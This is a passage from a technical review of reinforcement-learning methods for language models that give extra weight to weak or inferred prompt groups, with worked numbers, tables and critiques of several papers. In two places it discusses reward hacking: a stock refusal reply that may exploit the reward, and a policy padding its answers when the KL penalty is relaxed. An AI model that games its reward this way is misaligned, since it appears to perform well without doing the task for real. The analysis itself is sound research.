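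The paper's significance test does not test whether one method is better than the other. It compares the wins, ties and losses with an equal three-way split, so a large number of ties can make a result significant even if neither method is better. Against DPO, for example, the result was 29.6% wins, 40.9% ties and 29.5% losses. With 300 comparisons, a chi-squared test against equal thirds would give a p-value of about 0.02, although the two methods won almost equally often.

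A direct test of wins against losses would probably still favour the method over PPO with a fixed penalty. The smallest of the three leads is on harmful prompts, where about 120 independent comparisons would be enough for significance at the 5% level. But the test would only account for the choice of test prompts. Two runs of the same reinforcement-learning algorithm can produce noticeably different policies, and comparing more answers from a single pair of policies can't correct for that.

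### Data from other sources

To test generalisation, the team used harmful prompts from PKU-SafeRLHF, a different safety dataset, and news articles from CNN and the Daily Mail. The method still beat every opponent. It won more often than on the original data in most cases, except for slight drops against the fine-tuned model and DPO on summaries. Against PPO without a KL penalty, its loss rate on summaries fell from 32.2% to 12.8%.

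Zheng and colleagues take this as evidence that a policy trained to perform evenly across groups generalises better. It is some evidence, but a win rate depends on both policies. If PPO without the penalty had learned patterns specific to Reddit posts, it would do badly on news articles, and the other policy would win more often without having improved. Scoring each policy separately on the old and new data would show whether this happened.

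In one published example, a user asks for the easiest way to break into a house, and the policy replies, "That question is not appropriate for me to answer. Please ask something else." This is a better answer than those of the two comparison policies, which both describe how to get in. But it would fit almost any harmful prompt, much like the stock reply in the team's example of reward hacking. To tell whether this is also reward hacking, we would need to count how often the policy repeats the reply, especially for harmless questions such as the one about the sandwich.

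### Which part of the method helped

Each ablation removes one component and compares the rest of the method against PPO with a fixed penalty. The figures below are wins minus losses, in percentage points. The judge was probably GPT-4, since the team relied mainly on it after the first experiments.

| Version | Harmful prompts | Helpful prompts | Summaries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Variance penalty and adaptive KL | +14.5 | +22.8 | +16.4 |
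| Variance penalty only | +6.7 | +15.4 | +8.4 |
| Adaptive KL only | +1.0 | +3.9 | +4.9 |

Most of the improvement comes from the variance penalty, as the team says. The adaptive KL penalty helps little on its own, and its one-point lead on harmful prompts could easily be chance. But on every task, the lead from using both is larger than the sum of their separate leads. The adaptive penalty might help more when the policy is also being trained to improve on its weaker group, or the full method may just have had lucky runs. The team trained separate policies for dialogue and summaries, so luck in one wouldn't explain the other, but the results on harmful and helpful prompts probably come from the same dialogue policy, so one lucky run could explain both.

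All three versions use the classifier's inferred groups, because the adaptive KL penalty needs the classifier's probabilities even when the policy has no variance penalty. The table therefore can't show how much of the benefit depends on these particular groups. A control with random groups would be useful here, since random clusters produced more than half of the reduction in the F1 gap in EQPO's experiment.

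The team also compared its objective with Group DRO and Just Train Twice on the same inferred groups. This is a sensible way to test whether a variance penalty uses a given set of groups better than the alternatives. But since all the methods used the same groups, the comparison can't show whether those groups were worth finding.

The paper calls another baseline a "macro average", which normally means averaging the groups' means so that a small group counts as much as a large one. That would be a good control because it favours small groups without penalising the gap. But the printed formula subtracts the mean reward from the objective, which would weaken the incentive to answer well in every group and do nothing for the weaker one. Beating this baseline means little if the code did the same, but the comparison is more useful if the minus sign is a misprint.

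Another table gives results for different numbers of groups. In one row, the percentages for wins, ties and losses add up to 89, so at least one of them is wrong. The error may be trivial, but this is the only experiment on how many groups to use, and differences between settings would have to be much larger than 11 points to be reliable despite the error.

### What is in the groups

The main evidence for the groups themselves is a set of training curves. Reward rises quickly and fluctuates a lot in the better group, while it rises slowly and steadily in the weaker group. With the variance penalty, the two curves move closer together.

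The groups are expected to differ in reward because the classifier is trained to make them differ. As the six returns in the previous section showed, an unrestricted classifier can do this best by splitting the responses at a threshold on return, and this classifier is built on a network that predicts returns. The different shapes of the curves are more interesting, but as with the success-rate bins, the weaker group's average may rise slowly only because responses leave the group once they improve.

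The paper doesn't report how many dialogues from the helpful and harmless parts of Anthropic's dataset the classifier put in the weaker group. This would have been very easy to count, because the dataset records which part each dialogue belongs to. A strong match between the groups and these parts would have shown that the classifier had recovered a real division in the data without seeing the labels. If there had been no match, the most obvious explanation of the gap would have been ruled out. The paper also doesn't describe what the prompts or responses in either group have in common.

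The paper compares the distributions of reward on the training data. The scores form roughly a bell curve after training with its method and have a long tail after PPO. Zheng and colleagues interpret this as a sign that their policy doesn't rely on outliers or shortcuts. But I expect a variance penalty would shorten the tails whatever the groups contained, and a policy could follow one shortcut on every prompt and still produce a bell curve.

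Chen, Xiong and colleagues (2022) showed in *When Does Group Invariant Learning Survive Spurious Correlations?* that existing methods for learning from inferred groups can leave a classifier dependent on spurious correlations. To prevent this, the groups must fully expose that the correlation is false and contain each label in the same proportion. These conditions don't carry over directly to open-ended dialogue, which has no class labels. Even so, a difference in mean return doesn't show that anything like the first condition holds, because a group can score badly without containing any example that contradicts a shortcut.

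### When the reward model is wrong

The adaptive KL penalty relies on the assumption that a low reward means the policy still has something to learn. If the reward model has instead scored a good response too low, the method relaxes the penalty where the reward is least reliable.

Suppose the reward model undervalues short answers, and the policy gives a short, correct answer to a question. A padded version would score 1 point higher, but its KL term is 30. With a fixed penalty coefficient of 0.05, the penalty would be 1.5, so padding would lower the net reward. If the classifier gives the padded answer only a 0.1 probability of belonging to the better group, the penalty falls to 0.15, and padding would raise the net reward.

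The method has a partial defence against padding, because the classifier evaluates each response as well as the prompt. Once padded answers score well relative to the whole batch, their probability of belonging to the better group might rise to 0.9. The penalty would then be 1.35, and the policy would no longer gain from padding. The risk is therefore greatest for responses that score higher than the policy's other responses to the same prompt but still low relative to the rest of the batch. The same mechanism can also hold back real improvements, since a much better answer also gets a larger penalty.

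Other research supports the concern about distance from the starting model. *Adaptive Rollout Allocation for Online Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) calls the KL penalty essential in reinforcement learning from human feedback, because reward models are reliable only near the reference policy's distribution. *On the Robustness of Reward Models for Language Model Alignment*, by Hong, Lee and colleagues, finds that reward models trained in the standard way are prone to over-optimisation and generalise less well to unseen inputs. Loosening the penalty on hard prompts is therefore riskier here than in mathematics, where a program can check the answers.

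A safer rule would depend on how reliable the score is as well as how low it is. *Mitigating Reward Overoptimization via Lightweight Uncertainty Estimation* (Zhang, Ton and colleagues) estimates that reliability from the reward model's last-layer embeddings and uses it to make training more cautious. A combined rule could relax the KL penalty only where the score is low and the estimated uncertainty is small. It would still miss reward-model errors with low estimated uncertainty, such as a consistent bias toward long answers.

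### Later work

As of October 2026, no one seems to have independently replicated the method or reused its classifier in a later system. Part of the reason may be that GRPO has since become a common choice. It has no critic to attach the classifier to, so anyone using GRPO would have to train a separate network.

Related work has tended to use groups specified in advance rather than infer them. Ramesh and colleagues train for the worst of several known groups. *Towards Context-Invariant Safety Alignment for Large Language Models* (2026) also trains on a gap between groups, but constructs them in advance. It combines related prompts into a "meta-group", which includes both prompts with verifiable answers and open-ended ones. The algorithm estimates the gap between the two kinds of prompt from the responses that GRPO already samples, and this gap determines the strength of an additional training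 term.

Building the groups this way takes more preparation and can only address a weakness that someone has thought of beforehand. But if the policy does worse on the open-ended prompts in a meta-group, the researchers know which difference between the prompts to investigate. When a classifier finds a low-return group, the low returns could come from length, topic, chance or a mistake in the reward model.

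## Choosing how strongly to favour the hardest group

However the groups were formed, a training method needs a rule for how much extra weight to give the weakest one. In the earlier example, the variance penalty of Zheng and colleagues gave the weaker group roughly 2% extra weight. Group DRO is at the other extreme and gives the weakest group all the weight.

### Between the average and the worst group

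Group DRO's adversary puts all the weight on one group because doing so costs it nothing. A bonus for spreading the weights out changes that. With $M$ groups, the adversary now maximises

$$\sum_g q_gL_g-\frac1s\sum_g q_g\log q_g$$

The second term is the entropy of the weights divided by a constant $s$, the sharpness, and it is largest when all the weights are equal. At the maximum, moving a little weight from one group to another leaves the total unchanged, so $L_g-\frac1s(\log q_g+1)$ has the same value for every group. Solving for the weights gives

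$$q_g=\frac{e^{sL_g}}{\sum_j e^{sL_j}}$$

and putting these back into the adversary's total gives the soft worst-group objective, often called log-sum-exp:

$$F_s(\theta)=\frac1s\log\sum_g e^{sL_g(\theta)}$$

Its gradient is $\sum_g q_g\nabla L_g$, so training on it means weighting each group's gradient by $q_g$.

The sum inside the logarithm is at least its largest term, $e^{sL_{\max}}$, and at most $M$ times that term. Taking logarithms and dividing by $s$ gives

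$$L_{\max}\le F_s\le L_{\max}+\frac{\log M}{s}$$

A policy that minimises $F_s$ therefore has a worst-group loss within $(\log M)/s$ of the lowest achievable. For three groups with losses of 0.2, 0.5 and 0.9, the weights are:

| Sharpness | Weight, loss 0.2 | Weight, loss 0.5 | Weight, loss 0.9 | Error bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.23 | 0.31 | 0.46 | 1.10 |
| 5 | 0.03 | 0.12 | 0.86 | 0.22 |
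| 20 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 1.00 | 0.05 |

At sharpness $s = 1$ the bound is useless for losses between 0 and 1, though the weights still favour the hardest group over the easiest by two to one. The ratio between two weights is $e^{s\Delta}$, where $\Delta$ is the difference in loss, so the effect of a given sharpness depends on the scale of the losses. Someone who multiplies all the rewards by ten has to divide $s$ by ten to get the same weights.

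*Multi-Task GRPO* shows what can go wrong when training favours the hardest group very strongly. In its experiment, a small model was trained on three kinds of puzzle, with task weights updated to favour the task with the lowest reward. Nearly all the weight went to the current worst task and stayed there until another task became worse. After the early steps, Countdown, an arithmetic puzzle, got almost no weight.

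### Known groups as a comparison case

Ramesh and colleagues also use exponential weights, but theirs accumulate. Each time their algorithm draws an example from group $g$, it multiplies that group's weight by $\exp(a\,\ell N/N_g)$ and rescales all the weights so that they sum to one. Here $a$ is a step size, $\ell$ is the loss on the example, $N$ is the size of the dataset and $N_g$ is the size of the group. The factor $N/N_g$ compensates for small groups being drawn less often.

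Each group's weight thus depends on its total loss since training began, and the effective sharpness grows with time. With $a=0.01$ and a steady difference in loss of 0.4 between two groups, the group with the higher loss has about 1.5 times the other's weight after 100 updates and about 55 times after 1,000. Panaganti and colleagues use a moving average to avoid this build-up.

The main test used survey questions answered by people in Nigeria, Egypt, India, China and Japan. The prompt included the country, so the policy could give different answers for different countries. Over five runs, the robust method had lower loss and higher accuracy on the worst country than the same preference training without group weights.

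Training increased the weight on two countries, both of which had low accuracy before preference training started. If the paper numbers the countries in the order it lists them, these were Egypt and Japan, with 570 and 712 examples. China had the fewest examples, 309, so giving more weight to small groups would have favoured the wrong country.

Ramesh and colleagues report that, even with correct labels, favouring the hardest group gives no significant advantage when groups are similar in size and difficulty. They also warn that such methods often help the worst group at the expense of the average or the best group. They suggest a parameter for mixing the worst-group objective with the ordinary one, but leave its tuning to future work.

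### How a variance penalty can reward doing worse

Every weight in the soft objective is positive, so improving any group lowers $F_s$. With a variance penalty, improving a group can make the objective worse. Suppose one policy earns rewards of 0.9 and 0.5 on two equal groups, and another earns 0.5 on both. Their means are 0.7 and 0.5, and the variances of their group rewards are 0.04 and 0. With a penalty weight of $\beta$, the first policy scores $0.7-0.04\beta$ and the second scores 0.5. The second therefore scores higher once $\beta$ exceeds 5, although it does worse on one group and no better on the other.

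A strict worst-group objective gives both policies the same value, because the worst group earns 0.5 either way. That isn't ideal, but at least it doesn't reward damage. The soft objective gives the first policy a higher value at any finite sharpness.

Training can start to make the better group worse well before $\beta$ reaches 5. For $M$ equal groups with mean reward $\bar R$, the effective weight on group $g$ is

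$$\frac1M\Big(1-2\beta(R_g-\bar R)\Big)$$

which is negative when $R_g-\bar R>1/(2\beta)$. The better group above is 0.2 over the mean, so its weight turns negative at $\beta=2.5$. At $\beta=4$, a policy with rewards of 0.75 and 0.5 scores 0.5625, while the one with 0.9 and 0.5 scores 0.54. The poor results of Zheng and colleagues at $\beta=1$ may be a case of this.

*Multi-Task GRPO* starts from a similar idea: maximise average reward while keeping the difference between any two tasks below a tolerance $\varepsilon$. With $\varepsilon=0$, this constraint rules out rewards of 0.9 and 0.5 but allows 0.5 and 0.5. The paper therefore replaces it with an adversary that sets non-negative task weights, with a penalty of $\varepsilon$ for each unit of weight moved away from an equal split. The adversary gains by moving weight from a task only if that task's reward exceeds the worst task's by more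 than $\varepsilon$. With $\varepsilon=0.1$ and rewards of 0.9, 0.55 and 0.5, the weights become 0, 1/3 and 2/3. This suits a developer who can say how much inequality is tolerable, but a task outside the tolerance still loses all its weight.

### The weights already inside GRPO

Under GRPO, these group weights multiply an update that already favours some prompts. Kim, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Spend Your Rollouts Where It Counts*, derive an approximate size for the update from one prompt: the sum of the positive advantages, divided by the number of responses, times the difference between the average gradients of good and bad responses. If rewards are 0 or 1 and a fraction $p$ of the responses are correct, each correct response has an advantage of $(1-p)/\sqrt{p(1-p)}$. Multiplying by $p$ gives

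$$p\,\frac{1-p}{\sqrt{p(1-p)}}=\sqrt{p(1-p)}$$

This factor is 0.5 when half the responses are correct and 0.3 when a tenth are. Subtracting the mean without dividing by the standard deviation would give $p(1-p)$, which is 0.25 and 0.09 in these two cases, so standardisation helps hard prompts relative to those of medium difficulty.

That comparison assumes that the fraction of correct responses in the sample matches the true success rate, which is often impossible with only four responses. At a 10% success rate, four responses include both right and wrong answers only 34% of the time. The other 66% of the time, the responses are all wrong (or, very rarely, all right), so every advantage is zero and no group weight can help.

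| Success rate | $\sqrt{p(1-p)}$ | No signal, four responses | Average factor, four responses |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.50 | 13% | 0.40 |
| 25% | 0.43 | 32% | 0.31 |
| 10% | 0.30 | 66% | 0.15 |
| 2% | 0.14 | 92% | 0.03 |

The last column averages the factor over all possible samples, counting the empty ones as zero. If good and bad responses differ by about as much on each kind of prompt, a group with a 10% success rate needs 2.7 times the weight of a group at 50% to have the same influence per prompt. With losses of 0.9 and 0.5, a sharpness of 1 gives a weight ratio of only 1.5, so the hard group would still contribute less to the update than the 50% group. Equal influence requires a sharpness of about 2.4.

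Most of this handicap comes from the empty rollout groups. Among samples with both right and wrong answers, the average factor is 0.44 at a 10% success rate and 0.46 at 50%. *Multi-Task GRPO* corrects for the empty groups by discarding prompts without a signal and drawing more from the same task until the batch has the intended proportions. In its experiments, ARC, a set of puzzles about inferring a rule from examples, had far more empty rollout groups than the logic puzzles. Without the correction, ARC made up a much smaller share of the batch than its assigned weight.

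Harder tasks require extra generation. At a 10% success rate, the sampler has to try about 2.9 prompts for each one it keeps, compared with 1.1 at 50%. It also has a fixed limit on retries, so a nearly impossible task will still fall short of its share.

GRPO's loss is also a poor basis for setting the weights, for the same reason as in Prompt-GDRO, so *Multi-Task GRPO* sets them using the tasks' actual rewards. It uses GRPO's loss only to update the policy and measure its progress.

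*F-GRPO* (Plyusov, Gorbatovski and colleagues, 2026) also favours hard prompts, but without dividing them into groups. It multiplies each advantage by $(1-\hat p)^\gamma$, where $\hat p$ is the fraction of correct responses in the rollout group. With $\gamma=1$, the combined factor $(1-p)\sqrt{p(1-p)}$ is largest at a success rate of 25% rather than 50%. For a 7-billion-parameter model with eight responses per prompt, this raised pass@256 on mathematics from 64.1% to 70.3%. This mild correction needs no clusters or classifier, so anyone using group weights could try it first.

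Favouring the hardest group can conflict with training efficiently. Kim and colleagues generate a few trial responses to each prompt and postpone the prompts where fewer than 12.5% of them succeed. Their method reached plain GRPO's best accuracy with up to 1.9 times fewer responses, although with 16 responses per prompt it saved nothing in two of four settings. A developer who combined it with worst-group weights would postpone many of the same prompts that the weights are meant to favour.

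### Normalising by preference group

Instead of adding weights on top of GRPO, Wang, Peters and colleagues (2026), in *Personalized Group Relative Policy Optimization for Heterogenous Preference Alignment*, change the baseline. Their method, P-GRPO, keeps a running mean $\mu_c$ and standard deviation $\sigma_c$ of all the rewards seen for preference group $c$, and computes

$$A_i=\frac{R_i-\mu_c}{\sigma_c}=\frac{\sigma_G}{\sigma_c}A_i^{\text{GRPO}}+\frac{\mu_G-\mu_c}{\sigma_c}$$

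where $\mu_G$ and $\sigma_G$ are the mean and standard deviation of the current rollout group. The last term remains when all the responses get the same reward. If users in a group have had a mean reward of 0.3 and a standard deviation of 0.46, four failed responses each get an advantage of −0.65 instead of zero.

This makes those four answers less likely but doesn't show what a better answer would be. Moving away from wrong answers helps a little on a prompt that the policy occasionally solves. If the policy never solves the prompt, the effects cancel out over many samples because every possible answer is equally bad.

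P-GRPO favours groups whose rewards vary little. A low mean reward doesn't by itself increase a group's influence, so P-GRPO isn't a worst-group method. Each GRPO rollout group contains responses for a single user profile, so subtracting the mean already removes differences in reward level. This casts doubt on Wang and colleagues' argument that GRPO needs the change because it mixes up users with different reward levels.

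The main experiment used MovieLens, a set of film-viewing histories from about 6,000 users. The policy had to pick which of several candidate films a user watched next. K-means grouped the user profiles into ten clusters.

| Method | Accuracy | Gap between best and worst cluster |
|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 71.9% | 12.5 points |
| GRPO normalised by cluster within each batch | 73.7% | 11.2 points |
| Variational Preference Learning | 75.3% | 23.2 points |
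| P-GRPO | 75.7% | 11.3 points |

The accuracy gain over GRPO is statistically significant ($p=0.009$), but the gap hardly changed. The size of the gain is uncertain, because elsewhere the paper gives 65.8% for P-GRPO and 63.8% for GRPO with four candidate films. Average accuracy can also rise while the gap widens. Variational Preference Learning, which infers a hidden preference variable for each user, raised average accuracy by more than three points but nearly doubled the gap.

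The control with random clusters is the strongest part of the evidence. When the team assigned users to the ten clusters at random, the improvement disappeared, whereas random clusters kept some of the benefit in EQPO's experiment. Performance fell gradually to GRPO's level as the team replaced more of the correct assignments with random ones. The clusters here evidently carry some information about users, at least on this dataset.

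### Examples that absorb the weight

Any method that favours examples with high loss also favours mistakes in the data. Zhai, Dan and colleagues (2021) showed this in *DORO* with classifiers trained, without group labels, on the worst-scoring fraction of examples. On COMPAS, a dataset for predicting whether people will reoffend, two such methods did worse than ordinary training and their accuracy fluctuated. The team then removed 1,000 of the 5,049 training examples, taking out the 200 with the highest loss in each of five rounds, and both methods became accurate and stable. Flipping 20% of the remaining labels barely affected ordinary training but made both methods much worse.

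DORO ignores the small fraction of each batch with the highest losses, then trains on the highest-loss examples among the rest. Ignoring that fraction raised worst-group accuracy on CelebA from 66.4% to 72.2%, compared with 53.9% for ordinary training. The improvement on a dataset of toxic comments, from 63.9% to 68.0%, is less certain because the confidence intervals overlap.

*Contextures* (2025) acknowledges, in revisiting the COMPAS experiments, that high-loss examples aren't necessarily errors. The smallest group in CelebA makes up about 0.8% of the data. If those pictures had the highest losses, ignoring 1% of each batch could remove the whole group the method is meant to help. Ignoring 0.5% worked best, and larger fractions eventually lowered both average and worst-group accuracy.

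*Distributionally Robust Optimization with Adversarial Data Contamination* (2025) proposes two checks for methods that try to handle both outliers and hard groups. If there are no outliers, the method should reduce to ordinary worst-case training. If the training and test distributions are the same apart from contamination, it should reduce to ordinary outlier-robust learning. DORO passes the first check only if the user knows to set the ignored fraction to zero.

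When a program checks the answers, GRPO offers some protection against wrong answer keys, because a problem with a wrong key usually gives all-zero rewards and so produces no update. But the problem still lowers its group's mean reward. If 40% of the geometry problems have wrong keys, geometry can never score above 0.6, and a worst-group method will keep favouring it over algebra at 0.7 even after the policy has mastered every solvable geometry problem. *Multi-Task GRPO* could make this worse, because it gives extra weight to tasks that have stopped improving. GRPO offers less protection with a learned reward model, because four responses to a prompt rarely get exactly the same score, so misjudged prompts change the policy.

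### Small groups and other domains

Putting large weights on a small group makes the policy learn mostly from a few prompts. Suppose 100 of 10,000 prompts are in the hardest group and together receive half the weight. Each then counts 99 times as much as a prompt outside the group. The effective sample size, $1/\sum_i w_i^2$, is 396, so the weighted average is about as noisy as an unweighted average over 396 prompts. The policy may also memorise the 100 prompts, which would raise the group's training reward without making the policy better at similar prompts.

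Increasing one group's weight also takes weight from the others. Whether that hurts them depends on how their gradients interact, and Yu, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Harmony in Diversity*, use a first-order approximation to measure this. For two domains with gradients $g_A$ and $g_B$, weights $w_A$ and $w_B$, and a small step $\alpha$, the change in domain A's loss is about

$$-\alpha\big(w_A\lVert g_A\rVert^2+w_B\,g_A\cdot g_B\big)$$

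If the gradients both have length 1 and their dot product is −0.2, domain A improves at equal weights but gets worse with each step once its weight falls below one sixth. If the dot product is positive, A improves however little weight it has.

Yu and colleagues found sizable positive and negative interactions among mathematics, code, science, tool use and safety, which nearly cancelled out. Domains can therefore affect each other even when their total interaction is near zero, and changing their weights could upset the balance. The table gives average accuracy for Qwen3-8B, an 8-billion-parameter model. The first two columns use DAPO, the GRPO variant that discards prompts without a signal. The third adds the team's own method, Multi-domain Contrastive Policy Optimization (MCPO).

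| Domain | Trained separately | Trained together | Together, with MCPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 64.66 | 60.54 | 65.14 |
| Code | 34.76 | 29.89 | 35.64 |
| Science | 43.65 | 43.08 | 45.16 |
| Tool use | 61.80 | 56.42 | 61.02 |
| Safety | 71.45 | 71.29 | 73.88 |

Joint training lowered scores by four to five points in three domains and by almost nothing in the other two. Some of the drop may come from dilution rather than conflict, because a mixed batch contains fewer prompts from each domain. MCPO splits responses into segments and estimates which segments would help or harm one another if the policy trained on them. It then adds a loss term that strengthens the helpful links and keeps conflicting segments apart. MCPO recovered the lost points everywhere except in tool use, but it requires extra gradient calculations.

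The same experiments include an independent test of *Multi-Task GRPO*. Code was the weakest domain, and its average was 2.2 points higher than with GRPO on the 8-billion-parameter model and 1.0 point higher on a 4-billion-parameter one. Overall accuracy was within about 0.3 points of DAPO's on both. The benefit is much smaller than in the method's own paper, where it beat DAPO by 6 points on the worst puzzle task.

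### Setting the strength

The soft objective is the best default of those compared here, because it never rewards making a group worse and its strength is easy to adjust. A strict worst-group objective makes sense only when there are a few large, clean groups and preventing failure in any one of them justifies almost any loss of performance in the rest. With a variance penalty, $\beta$ should stay below $1/(2(R_{\text{best}}-\bar R))$ to keep every weight positive.

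The sharpness $s$ can be set by deciding how much more a group should count for a given gap in loss. If a group whose loss is 0.2 higher should count three times as much, then $s=(\ln 3)/0.2\approx5.5$. Under GRPO, part of that extra weight only makes up for empty rollout groups, unless the sampler replaces them.

The result should be compared with the noise in the group means. If ten groups each have a true success rate of 50%, and each rate is estimated from 25 prompts with one response per prompt, the group with the lowest estimate will typically appear about 0.15 worse than it is. At a sharpness of 5.5, that error alone more than doubles the group's weight. Averaging over four times as many prompts halves the error. Discovered groups need an even lower sharpness, because their membership may be wrong as well as their means.

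The only way to find the right strength is to try several and check the results on each known domain separately. *Multi-Task GRPO* did this on nine puzzle tasks, using a setting that controls how much the task weights depend on low reward rather than slow improvement. A high value gave the best worst-task accuracy, 16 points above GRPO, but lowered the average. A low value produced larger relative gains on the hard tasks but did worse than DAPO on the easy ones.

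Such a comparison needs some group labels. Zhai and colleagues tried choosing among trained models without them, for example by the loss on the worst fraction of the validation data, and found no satisfactory rule. Labelling a small validation set, like the 119 pictures that were enough for Just Train Twice, is therefore probably a better use of effort than designing a more elaborate objective.

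## When a performance gap reveals a domain and when it does not

A weighting rule uses the performance gap between groups regardless of its cause, but whether extra weight on the weaker group will help depends on that cause. Suppose an algorithm splits 1,000 prompts into two equal groups, and the policy succeeds on 76% of one and 44% of the other. The table lists five possible causes of this gap.

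| Cause | What the weaker group might contain | Suitable response |
|---|---|---|
| A real domain | Mostly mathematics | Train more on mathematics, or collect more of it |
| Difficulty that cuts across domains | The hardest prompts from every subject | Choose prompts by success rate |
| Errors in the reward | Good short answers that the reward model scores too low | Repair the reward before adding weight |
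| Sampling noise | Ordinary prompts with unlucky responses | Sample more responses and leave the weights alone |
| A surface feature that goes with one of the above | Long prompts, most of which are mathematics | Find out what lies behind the feature |

These causes overlap. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) points out that the same annotator can be very reliable on some types of prompt and much less so on others. A weak group could therefore consist entirely of legal questions and look like a domain, when the real problem is that annotators judge legal answers badly. Difficulty is also ambiguous. *Mitigating Spurious Correlations with Memorization-Guided Dataset De-Biasing* (2026) argues that spurious features dominate the usual difficulty scores, so a "hard" example may just be one where the usual shortcut doesn't work.

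Some errors come from the test setup. *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning* (2025) found that the accuracy of several mathematics models depended heavily on how long their answers were allowed to be. Prompts that need long answers would look hard under a tight limit, and raising the limit would help more than any weighting.

Methods that look for weak groups are also very good at finding errors. *Like Oil and Water* (2025) applied such methods to training data containing deliberately corrupted examples. The methods often assigned between 98.2% and 100% of the corrupted examples to a minority group, a higher share than for the real minority group.

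Noise is the easiest cause to rule out if someone fixed the groups in advance. With one response per prompt, the standard error of the gap above is about 0.03, so a gap of 0.32 can't be luck. Noise is harder to rule out if the groups were found by searching for a gap. If 20 independent, irrelevant features each split the prompts in half, the widest gap will typically be about 0.07, and an unrestricted classifier can reach a gap of 1. In *Robust Inference Methods for Latent Group Panel Models under Possible Group Non-Separation*, Akgün and Okui (2025) derive tests that account for the search by conditioning on the grouping that the algorithm found. Their tests are for linear models of panel data, meaning repeated observations of the same people or firms, and nobody seems to have adapted them to rollouts.

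### Long prompts or mathematics prompts

Suppose the 1,000 prompts consist of 500 mathematics prompts, 90% of them long, and 500 chat prompts, 10% of them long. The policy succeeds on 40% of the mathematics and 80% of the chat, whatever the length. The long prompts are then 450 mathematics and 50 chat, with an average success rate of

$$\frac{450\times0.4+50\times0.8}{500}=0.44$$

and the short ones average 0.76 by the same calculation. Length has no effect here, yet it produces a gap of 0.32. In general, the gap between two such groups is the difference in their share of mathematics times the real gap between the subjects, here $(0.9-0.1)\times(0.8-0.4)$.

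Now suppose that length affects the success rate, and the policy succeeds on 44% of long prompts and 76% of short ones, whatever the subject. The gap by length is the same as before, and more data would only give a more precise estimate of it.

| Prompts | Number | Success if only subject matters | Success if only length matters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long mathematics | 450 | 0.40 | 0.44 |
| Short mathematics | 50 | 0.40 | 0.76 |
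| Long chat | 50 | 0.80 | 0.44 |
| Short chat | 450 | 0.80 | 0.76 |

Someone with subject labels could use the 100 unusual prompts (the short mathematics and the long chat) to determine which explanation is correct. The other 900 prompts are nearly useless for this, because the two explanations differ by only 0.04 on them.

Without subject labels, one can shorten the long prompts without changing their content and rerun the policy. Their average stays at 0.44 if subject causes the gap and rises to 0.76 if length does. The editing has to be careful, because cutting a distracting detail from a mathematics problem makes it easier as well as shorter.

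Padding prompts with whitespace avoids that difficulty because it makes them longer without adding content. *Context Length Alone Hurts LLM Performance Despite Perfect Retrieval* (2025) tested this and found that performance usually fell, so length alone can lower performance. One exception was Google's Gemini, which did 8.6% better on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, at the 30K padding length.

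*Signal or Noise?* (2026) separated the effect of a prompt's length from the effect of its content by adding either instructions or irrelevant text of the same length to web-development prompts. The instructions lowered the performance of Anthropic's Sonnet model by 4.2 percentage points, of which length accounted for 3.3. For GPT-5.1 and DeepSeek, the extra length was essentially harmless, and the content of the instructions caused the drop. So even after an experiment shows why one policy does badly on long prompts, another policy may do badly on them for a different reason.

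### What pooled data cannot show

The prompt example leaves open whether a better algorithm could find the cause without new data or labels. *ZIN* proves that in general it can't. Its example uses handwritten digits with two features, shape and colour, and a label of 0 or 1. The data come from two equally large environments, the usual term in this literature for groups of data collected under different conditions. The table shows how often each feature matches the label under two different causal processes.

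| Process | Environment | Shape matches | Colour matches |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shape causes the label | A | 75% | 80% |
| | B | 75% | 90% |
| Colour causes the label | A | 80% | 85% |
| | B | 70% | 85% |

In the pooled data, shape matches the label 75% of the time and colour 85% under both processes. The full distributions are also identical: both features match in 63.75% of cases, only shape in 11.25%, only colour in 21.25%, and neither in 3.75%. An algorithm given only the pooled data must return the same answer for both processes, so it is wrong about one of them. Anyone who knows which environment each example came from can look for the feature whose match rate stays constant across environments.

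The general theorem states that for any distribution of inputs and labels with a spurious feature, another process produces the same distribution but has different invariant features, at least one of which was spurious under the original process. An algorithm that finds the right features from pooled data must therefore rely on a further assumption.

EIIL assumes that the reference model prefers the spurious feature. *ZIN* tested EIIL on both processes, using test data in which the spurious feature matched the label only 10% of the time. When shape was the cause, the results were close to those Creager and colleagues reported for coloured digits. When colour was the cause, EIIL scored 17.8%, compared with 80.1% for ordinary training and 84.7% for invariant learning with the true environments.

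Checking how well each feature predicts the label does not help either. *FiLoRA* (2026) measured this on RAVDESS, a dataset of acted emotions, and found that surface features of the picture predicted the label about as well as the actors' expressions did.

### Auxiliary variables

The remedy in *ZIN* is an auxiliary variable $Z$, such as the time or place at which someone collected each example. The method learns a function $\rho(Z)$ that assigns examples to environments and trains it to make the violation of invariance as large as possible. Unlike EIIL, it can't use the label or pick out individual examples unless $Z$ gives them away. Two conditions must hold:

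$$H(Y\mid X_v,\rho(Z))=H(Y\mid X_v)\quad\text{for every }\rho$$

$$H(Y\mid X_s^k)-H(Y\mid X_s^k,\rho(Z))\ge C>0\quad\text{for some }\rho$$

Here $H$ is the remaining uncertainty about the label $Y$, $X_v$ is the set of invariant features, and $X_s^k$ is any one spurious feature. The first condition holds when $Z$ adds no information about the label once the invariant features are known. The second holds when every spurious feature's relationship with the label changes across some grouping based on $Z$.

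In the prompt example, let success be the label and let $Z$ be the website that each prompt came from. Suppose a second website supplies equal numbers of mathematics and chat prompts, and half of each are long. If subject is the cause, mathematics prompts succeed 40% of the time on both sites, while the success rate for long prompts rises from 44% on the first site to 60% on the second. If length is the cause, the rate for long prompts stays at 44%, while the rate for mathematics prompts rises from 47% to 60%. Comparing the websites therefore distinguishes the two causes, as shortening the prompts would, provided the second site's mathematics isn't simply easier.

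*ZIN* proves that the two conditions suffice, given some technical assumptions, and that its own method fails if either is violated. Another method might succeed with different assumptions. The first condition rules out groups computed from the label, from the input and label together, or separately for each example, as in EIIL. If success is treated as the label, the same reasoning counts against using success-rate bins or clusters of reward vectors to find causes, because the group reveals the outcome.

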